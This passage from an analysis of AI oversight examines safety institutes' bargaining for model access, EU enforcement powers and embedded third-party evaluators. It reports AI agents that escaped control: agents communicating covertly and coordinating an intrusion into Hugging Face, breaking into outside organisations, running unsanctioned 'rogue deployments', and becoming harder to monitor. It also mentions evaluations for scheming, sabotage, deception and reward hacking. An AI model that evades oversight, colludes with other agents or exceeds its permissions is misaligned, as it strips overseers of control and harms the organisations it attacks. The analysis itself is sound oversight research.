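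The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern if a model is good at finding security flaws, since each extra copy could leak. A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested earlier American models before release, so going second had not always meant being shut out. The second tester is in effect denied access before release if the developer launches without waiting for it. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before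 Politico's story.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the claim the next day (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), but got no immediate response from representatives of President Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence for the reversal was therefore weaker at that point than for the request, which a British official had confirmed. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation.

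#### A missing verdict and a shared mistake

UK AISI had no chance to reach a verdict on Mythos 5.1 before its launch, so the dispute is a poor example of two regulators making the same mistake. But losing a check can be as harmful as sharing a mistake. In the earlier beta-factor example, going from two bodies to one raises the chance of total failure from 5.2% to 20%. If Anthropic's announcement was accurate, no foreign institute could have had the model at launch, which means one decision in Washington could remove every foreign check at once.

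At least the press reported within days that the British verdict was missing, and governments knew not to count it. A restricted version of the model would have been more misleading, because the institute could have published a normal-looking report with a gap that few readers noticed. Accepting the American results would also have been risky, because Britain would have appeared to have a second opinion while repeating the first, much as foreign aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX.

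The dispute also casts doubt on the idea that developers alone control access. The White House made the request, but Anthropic withheld the model, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it would have preferred to share it. A developer that disliked a strict foreign tester might welcome such a request. Retaliation by Anthropic isn't needed to explain the decision, because the White House's request also covered OpenAI and its stated reason was security. The timing could still look suspicious, since Mythos 5.1 launched only weeks after reports that the British institute's test had gone badly wrong with Mythos 5, but nothing in the reporting meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture by industry.

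### Evidence that developers do not control

Defenders of a network can reply that oversight bodies don't depend entirely on early access, because anyone can test a public model after its release. UK AISI could have bought ordinary access to Opus 5.5 on the day it launched, without asking Washington. But it would have had the version with safeguards, and customers would already have been using the model. Mythos 5.1 was harder to access even after launch because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. The reply is therefore weakest for models that developers consider too dangerous for general sale.

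An institute has much more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It can remove the safeguards, retrain the model, study its inner workings and keep its own test questions secret. It can take as long as it likes and publish whatever it finds. Open-weight models are therefore useful for discovering that a test is too easy or that a type of danger exists. But testing them doesn't show whether a particular closed model has the same fault, and developers still control access to open-weight models before publishing them.

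Victims of an incident have their own evidence, but they see only their side of the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the July attack with the help of an open-source model, so OpenAI did not control the company's account. Ajeya Cotra, who follows AI for a living and was later one of the outside investigators who examined the agents' behaviour for METR, badly misjudged the incident from the public information. After reading OpenAI's first public post, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created several helpers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that 1,200 separate agents had found a forbidden way to communicate and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

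Incident reports should become more common. A US government task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Mandatory reports are harder to avoid than voluntary ones, but developers still write them, so a misleading report can give every regulator that relies on it the same false impression.

Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps because employees know which versions the company kept from testers and what its own tests found. An informant's photographs helped expose PIP after regulatory checks had failed for years. But regulators cannot count on a whistleblower coming forward, and they may still need the developer's permission to check a tip about an unreleased model.

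## Bargaining for model access jointly or separately

An institute without legal powers has to bargain for access to unreleased models. It can offer a developer expert testing, and the developer can then tell customers that a government has examined its product. In return, the institute wants time to test, versions without safeguards, and the freedom to publish its findings. Institutes can negotiate separately with each developer, or several can negotiate together and refuse to test until they all get acceptable terms.

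### Dividing the gains

Workers face a similar choice when they bargain with an employer. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organise together. In the model, the groups unite if the firm can partly replace one with the other (substitutes) and stay apart if each makes the other more valuable (complements).

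An AI institute has its endorsement to offer. In this example, that means only that the developer may say the institute tested its model. An institute that promised a favourable report in return for access would already be captured.

Suppose that two institutes can each offer a developer an endorsement in return for model access. One endorsement is worth 8 to the developer and two are worth 10, and the two sides split the gain from any agreement equally. If the institutes negotiate separately, each expects the other to sign, so its own endorsement adds only 2 to the developer's total and it wins access worth 1. If they negotiate jointly, the developer gets neither endorsement without an agreement, so the gain is the full 10 and the institutes win access worth 5 between them.

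Now suppose one endorsement is worth 2 and two are worth 10. If each institute expects the other to sign, its own endorsement adds 8, so each wins 4 and the pair wins 8. Joint bargaining would still win them only 5.

| One endorsement is worth | Two are worth | Institutes' total, separate talks | Institutes' total, joint talks | Developer keeps, separate talks | Developer keeps, joint talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
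| 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

When one endorsement is worth 8, the developer can get most of what it wants from either institute, so neither can demand much in return. When one is worth 2, most of the value comes from having both, and the developer has to share that value with each institute in separate talks but only once in joint talks. The institutes get more by bargaining jointly whenever one endorsement is worth more than half as much as two.

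Both effects grow with the number of institutes. If ten endorsements are worth 10 to the developer and losing any one reduces that value by only 0.2, ten institutes bargaining separately get 0.1 each, or 1 in total, while together they would get 5. But if three institutes' endorsements are worth 10 together and nothing if any is missing, each institute would ask for 5, and the developer would reject the combined demand of 15. The institutes may then need to coordinate to get any deal at all.

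Horn and Wolinsky also considered how the firm might interfere in the workers' choice. In the example where one endorsement is worth 8, the developer could offer one institute 3 to sign alone, which is more than the 2.5 it would get as an equal share of a joint deal. The other institute would then get 1, and the developer would keep 6 instead of 5. So an institute that gets unusually good terms on its own may unintentionally weaken the others.

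Institutes of unequal standing may not agree to bargain jointly even when they would win more in total. Suppose an American endorsement alone is worth 9, a British one alone is worth 3, and the two together are worth 10. In separate talks, the Americans win 3.5 and the British 0.5. A joint deal would bring them 5 in total, but if they split it equally, the Americans would get 2.5, less than they would win separately.

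Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, are more pessimistic about joint bargaining. In their model, the two sides bargain over employment as well as wages, and a joint union leaves at least one group of workers worse off even if the groups are not complements. A merged union has roughly the average bargaining power of its members, so the stronger group loses some power by joining. The merged union also moderates its demands, because a higher wage for one group leaves less for the other. In extreme cases, it wins a large mark-up for one group while the other gets only the competitive wage.

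AI institutes also bargain over several things at once, such as the length of a test and the number of staff who may take part. A joint negotiator could win the British institute three extra weeks of testing by giving up Kenya's access. The comparison is loose, though, because Upmann and Müller assume that the firm cannot produce anything without workers from each group, whereas a developer can sell a model that no government has tested.

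### Whether endorsements replace or complete one another

Nobody has measured how much a developer benefits from a second government's endorsement. If developers mainly want to reassure the public, one endorsement can probably substitute for another. CSIS compared AI institutes to the American agency that rates new cars' safety out of five stars, and suggested that developers could advertise passing an institute's tests much as carmakers advertise their ratings. A buyer who already trusts one such rating gains little from a second.

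Developers also benefit from the faults that testers find. Two institutes that use the same methods will find many of the same faults, so the second will have less to offer in exchange for access. The overlap that makes institutes likely to miss the same danger also weakens their bargaining position, while an institute with an unusual skill can ask for more access.

Endorsements that open different markets are neither substitutes nor complements if sales in one market don't affect sales in the other. They become complements if, for example, a multinational bank will buy a model only after every country where it operates has tested it. Customers who come to expect a full set of endorsements could also become suspicious when one is missing. Neither situation seems common yet. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test, which suggests that it could manage without one, although another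 possible reason is that the White House asked it to keep the model from the British.

For most voluntary institutes, the example in which one endorsement is worth 8 seems more realistic than the one in which it is worth 2, so they would probably win more access by bargaining jointly. Joint bargaining might also protect the strictest institutes. A developer will value an endorsement less if it expects the institute to publish something embarrassing. If that lowers the value of a lone institute's endorsement from 8 to 4, the access the institute wins falls from 4 to 2. A developer that bargains with each institute separately can therefore give lenient institutes more access without asking any institute to change a finding.

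### American and British agreements

Each government has made its own arrangements. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. That autumn its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on tests. According to CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October urging Congress to give the institute a basis in law, which suggests they saw value in having a US government tester.

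In May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI plan. The new agreements cover tests before and after release as well as joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not say in its announcement how long testers get with a model or what they may publish.

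These agreements are already a form of joint bargaining within one government. Staff from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and a task force of specialists from across the government gives feedback on them. A developer therefore doesn't have to negotiate with each agency, and the agencies don't compete to offer the easiest test. But one cabinet secretary's instructions led to new terms with both of the original developers, so a policy change in Washington can affect every agency that relies on CAISI's access.

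The British institute also depends on voluntary cooperation. In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum on close collaboration between their institutes, and Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. Late that year the American and British institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Institutes can test jointly without bargaining jointly, because they can share a test plan while each keeps its own agreement with the developer. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the British, which showed how little the earlier cooperation guaranteed.

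#### The August 2026 framework

The US government added a second route to early access in 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a way to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that participation is voluntary and that talks on the next steps had begun.

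According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability under the order. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is long compared with the week or less that some testers get.

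Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the NSA has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict outside work, to act as independent assessors, and it wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Using independent assessors would take time and money, but several suitable centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

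The classified threshold is also a problem for a network of institutes, because those without access to it can't check whether the NSA has wrongly decided that a model falls below it.

### How the EU's legal powers change the bargain

A legal power to demand access changes what happens when talks fail. In the earlier example, one endorsement is worth 8 to the developer and two are worth 10. An institute that negotiates alone gets access worth 1, because the developer loses only 2 by refusing and the two sides split that equally. If refusal also brought a penalty of 6, the developer would lose 8, and an equal split would give the institute access worth 4. The institute's position would no longer depend mainly on whether another institute had signed.

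The penalty has to be credible. If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the regulator will impose it, the threat is worth 1.5 and the institute wins 1.75. A developer can also leave the market, so the most a regulator can demand depends on how much the developer's sales there are worth.

The EU has had such powers since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is enough for a company to be fined. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

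The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model only in two cases, and only after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do so if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. An alert from the office's scientific panel can prompt a risk investigation. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

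Once the European Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can demand much more access than voluntary testers usually get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves), and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' work, which addresses the worry that a developer could learn an evaluator's secret test questions by watching.

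The implementing regulation also requires the Commission, when assessing an outside expert's independence, to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with it in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can take interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds apparent evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

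#### What the EU had done by December 2026

So far the EU has used the mildest of these powers. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

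After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations over the summer, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the threat had been linked to specific incidents. The Commission then sent both companies information requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also asking about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

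In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet used its power to demand access to either company's models over the incidents.

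The answer to an information request comes from the developer. The German and British regulators learned little by asking PIP to explain its late reports. An evaluation would give the Commission evidence of its own. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They point out that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

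Limited staff could make the threat less credible, because a small team can demand a model's weights more easily than it can analyse them. The enforcement team had 38 people when it started work, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain, one of the letter's signatories, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

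The other problem is that the AI Act exempts research. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the Act doesn't cover these models, the EU will have the least power over unreleased models, where other institutes most need help.

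### What a joint deal would cost

The EU's powers are an example of joint bargaining, since 27 countries act through one AI Office. A developer might ignore a demand from Malta or Estonia alone, but it would find it much harder to give up the whole European market. Acting jointly also means that the 27 countries get only one check on a general-purpose model. If the AI Office asks for the wrong version, no national regulator with the same powers will ask for the right one.

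A joint deal among voluntary institutes would involve the same trade-off. Suppose two institutes each have their own contract with a developer, and each contract's terms hide the danger in 20% of dangerous models. If the two contracts do this independently, the danger is hidden from both institutes in only 4% of dangerous models. Now suppose the institutes negotiate a joint contract with better terms, which hide the danger in 10% of dangerous models. Each institute can see the danger more often than before, but the chance that neither can see it rises from 4% to 10%.

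The joint contract looks better if the separate contracts are similar. If each separate contract leaves its institute blind in 20% of cases, and half of that comes from restrictions in both contracts, both institutes are blind in about 11% of cases, slightly more than the 10% under the joint contract. This may be the more realistic case, because a developer has good reason to offer every institute the same standard terms. Institutes that separately sign the same standard contract have the shared blind spots of a joint deal but not its bargaining power.

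A joint contract also lets a developer cut off every institute at once, though it would lose more by doing so than by dropping one institute under separate contracts. In the example where one endorsement is worth 8, a developer that drops one of two separate institutes loses 2 in endorsements but saves the 1 it was spending on access, a net loss of 1. If it ends a joint deal, it loses 10 and saves 5, a net loss of 5. Joint access should therefore end less often, but when it does, no institute still has access and can report what happened.

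Developers also have a legitimate reason to want common terms. CSIS warned that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. If one contract saves the developer enough money, both sides can gain. In the example where one endorsement is worth 2, if a joint deal saves the developer 2, the gain to be shared rises from 10 to 12 and the institutes' half rises from 5 to 6. The institutes would still get more, 8, by bargaining separately. A developer's enthusiasm for a common contract therefore doesn't show that the contract is good for the institutes.

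The Network would be the obvious group to negotiate a joint deal, but its members want different things. CAISI has instructions to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules, so it would be an awkward partner in demanding more from them. The other institutes could leave it out, but they would then lose the endorsement that developers probably value most. They could also agree only on minimum terms and let each member ask for more, which would keep some variety in what the institutes see. That works only if the contract does not require the developer to give every institute whatever it gives one of them. Otherwise, the developer might have to grant each extra request ten times over, and would have good reason to refuse.

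## The few evaluation organisations that serve both developers and governments

A government that can't get the access it wants from a developer may turn to a private evaluator that already has it. METR, a nonprofit in California, has carried out trial risk assessments with five American developers. It also advises the EU AI Office and works with UK AISI. If METR misjudges a danger, both bodies could adopt the mistake, even though they have separate laws, budgets and staff.

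### Who evaluates for whom

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and UK AISI is both a partner and a funder. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the EU AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, so two important European oversight bodies share an outside adviser on the same danger. METR also belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety and to California's cybersecurity task force. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, though the companies give it large amounts of free model use.

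In July 2026 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire examines their inner workings. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Accenture, a large consulting firm, entered the market in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty.

The table leaves out undocumented relationships, so "not stated" does not mean that none exists.

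| Evaluator | Developers | Government work | Payment by developers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | UK AISI (partner and funder), EU AI Office (contract), NIST consortium | None, but free model use | 25 technical staff listed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Six people in its OpenAI team |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Not stated | None for its current pilot, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not stated |
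| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Helps governments use AI; no testing work stated | Anthropic pays | Expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years |

Anthropic named three evaluators in the autumn of 2026 and OpenAI named four. Only METR is on both lists, so they include six organisations in total. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that three private laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had tested its models alongside the American and British institutes. Two of the three were among the four evaluators that OpenAI chose in November 2026. The heads of METR and Apollo have both spoken to the US Senate about misbehaving AI.

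On this evidence, the evaluation market is less concentrated than the credit-rating business was before 2008, and new firms are entering it. METR is the only organisation well documented as serving both developers and governments. That one case still matters because METR works on loss of control, which governments would find especially hard to investigate without a developer's help.

### How evaluators moved inside the companies

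Outsiders have tested unreleased models for several years. OpenAI has given them early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, laboratory planning, deception and the model's ability to work alone for long periods. Embedded evaluation goes further by placing the evaluator's staff inside the company, where they can watch a model during training and question the people building it.

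The idea of embedding evaluators spread quickly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to do this in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

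The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains a weaker commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge by sending a model to an outside laboratory for a week.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September and had admitted a METR team by 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He reads this as an apparent retreat but hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

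### What the agreements allow

METR has six people working at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's permission. However, Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic therefore can't stop METR from reporting that a risk is high, but it may be able to make METR remove the evidence that would convince a sceptic.

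Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that some safety information would help criminals or competitors if it became public. Evaluators can read that information and publish their conclusions. The public learns more than it would if nothing were disclosed, but many governments have to trust the same few evaluators.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower, and each evaluator has a different task. Apollo has four questions:

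- Did training reward models for subverting human control?
- Can strong tests provoke such behaviour?
- Has it happened while OpenAI was using models internally?
- Would monitors detect the reasoning behind it?

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

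A further restriction is that Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours, but it also gives the company some control over an evaluator's best source of unexpected information.

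METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can test the relevant checkpoints and read records of training, evaluations and monitoring. The two have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

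Transluce's six weeks of access began in early December and cover OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Transluce can read models' unedited reasoning and use some of its own tests. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

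Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make training safer, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but governments shouldn't count it as another audit. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in favour of Goodfire's independence, since an evaluator that hopes to be bought by its client could have a strong reason to please it.

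The four evaluators have different tasks, so together they cover more ground, but they don't all check for the same danger. Apollo and METR both look for misbehaviour during training, so one might catch something the other missed. But if Transluce overlooks a weakness in OpenAI's deception tests, Goodfire may have no reason to examine those tests.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes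 rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

Accenture's arrangement raises a different concern because Anthropic is paying it, as in the issuer-pays model of credit-rating agencies. The payment is awkward because Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should see and report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic, but its new evaluation business may need Anthropic much more than the rest of the firm does.

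### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought a figure above two was plausible, though it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

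METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. METR did not use the unreleased models itself and did not ask to. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

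That estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. An index that combines many test scores showed progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR put AI's share of the recent speed-up at roughly 80%, again as a subjective estimate.

Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could state its main conclusions and listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made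 the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

The episode is fairly good evidence that METR will contradict a company it depends on, even over the difference between 1.97 and 2. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But contradicting Anthropic about speed may be easier than reporting a dangerous fault, because investors may like to hear that a company is progressing faster than it admitted.

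Shared dependence on one evaluator is a risk even when that evaluator is honest. If METR has misread the redacted evidence, officials in ten countries who rely on its estimate will all be wrong, and none of them could find the error by reading the report more carefully. The most useful second opinion would come from another evaluator with access to the same material. Anthropic has other evaluators, including Accenture, but Accenture's announced tasks are mainly testing models and their safeguards, not measuring the pace of research.

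Before METR's study came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on experts' opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Because the field is so young, publishing the evidence lets other researchers discover when an honest evaluator has used a poor method, as well as exposing a biased one.

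### What METR conceded to keep its access

METR has given some evidence of how dependence on access affects its reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

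METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the design of the study and smaller decisions. It challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company joined and then left.

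Some of these choices were ordinary caution, since a careful evaluator should leave out a claim it can't defend. METR also stands by its conclusions. But all the concessions favoured the companies, and the same organisation made them for all four. If four separate evaluators had written the reports, one might have fought harder over a redaction and shown the others that they could win.

METR's terms have improved, however. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. The companies in this study could approve the release of their own private information but not METR's overall report. By November, METR could also say whether redactions had affected its findings. Developers who want METR's endorsement have few close substitutes for it, which may have helped METR win these rights.

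### A simulation of how one evaluator's errors spread

Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone if METR had been less independent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists the effects of evaluator independence among the questions that are difficult to study with real data, and presents a simulation for exploring such questions. The simulation contains six AI companies, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In one version, language models make the organisations' monthly decisions, and in another, all the actors follow fixed rules.

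Each simulated company has a skill level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. The evaluator's tests assign a weight to each skill. Companies can't see the exact weights, but they learn from their scores which kinds of investment raise them. Customers have different needs, and the tests give reasoning and coding more weight than customers do. A company can therefore climb the rankings by improving skills that its customers value less.

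Errors in an evaluator's scores spread even if the evaluator is honest, because many actors see the same scores. Customers use them to choose products, funders use them to decide where to invest, and the regulator sees them but can't observe the companies' true abilities. A company that gained influence over the evaluator could push for tests that reward what it already does well, and the biased scores would reach all the same people.

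The main experiment compared public tests with tests whose questions and weights stayed private. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, and on most tests it narrowed the gap between companies' scores and their customers' satisfaction. On a few, the gap widened because the private tests weighted abilities differently, which moved the scores further from what customers needed.

This result is about secrecy, so it doesn't estimate how much an evaluator would favour a developer that paid it. Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses, not to make predictions. They set customers' needs by hand and note that the gap between scores and satisfaction results partly from how they defined the model. The simulated evaluator also has no competitor, so the simulation is more useful for studying how one source's errors spread than whether a second evaluator would correct them.

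### How new state laws could change the market

Several American states want independent bodies to check AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, summarise the laws:

- **Illinois** (SB 315, July 2026) requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028.
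- **California** (SB 813, September 2026) lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the designation need it by 2028, but developers do not have to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
- **Connecticut** (HB 5222, May 2026) created a pilot in which the state can choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems against state standards.

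The Illinois law creates demand for evaluators, and the California law may increase the supply by giving unknown firms a credential to show clients. Together they could help new evaluators enter the market. Accenture's planned investment suggests that large firms expect the market to grow. Losing a client would also do less harm to bigger evaluators that have more of them.

The laws could instead send several states to the same firms. Suppose three states each want an assessment of the same developer, and each picks at random from the same five qualified evaluators. The chance that at least two of them pick the same evaluator is 52%. With 20 evaluators, it falls to about 14%. The overlap could be much greater if developers choose, since hiring one firm whose report satisfies every state would save them money and effort.

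Kalkar and colleagues want findings to apply only to a specific version and use of an AI system, and they oppose transferring them automatically to another jurisdiction. Under this rule, Connecticut could not automatically accept an audit that a firm had prepared for Illinois. But the same firm could still audit the same developer again for Connecticut, using the same methods and perhaps making the same mistake.

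Federal proposals would add a different way for evaluators to be captured together, because one department would decide who could do the work. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. An earlier draft bill would have made CAISI the main licensing body. Either law would greatly increase the demand for evaluators, but if the department licensed only firms that were friendly to the industry, having many of them would offer little protection.

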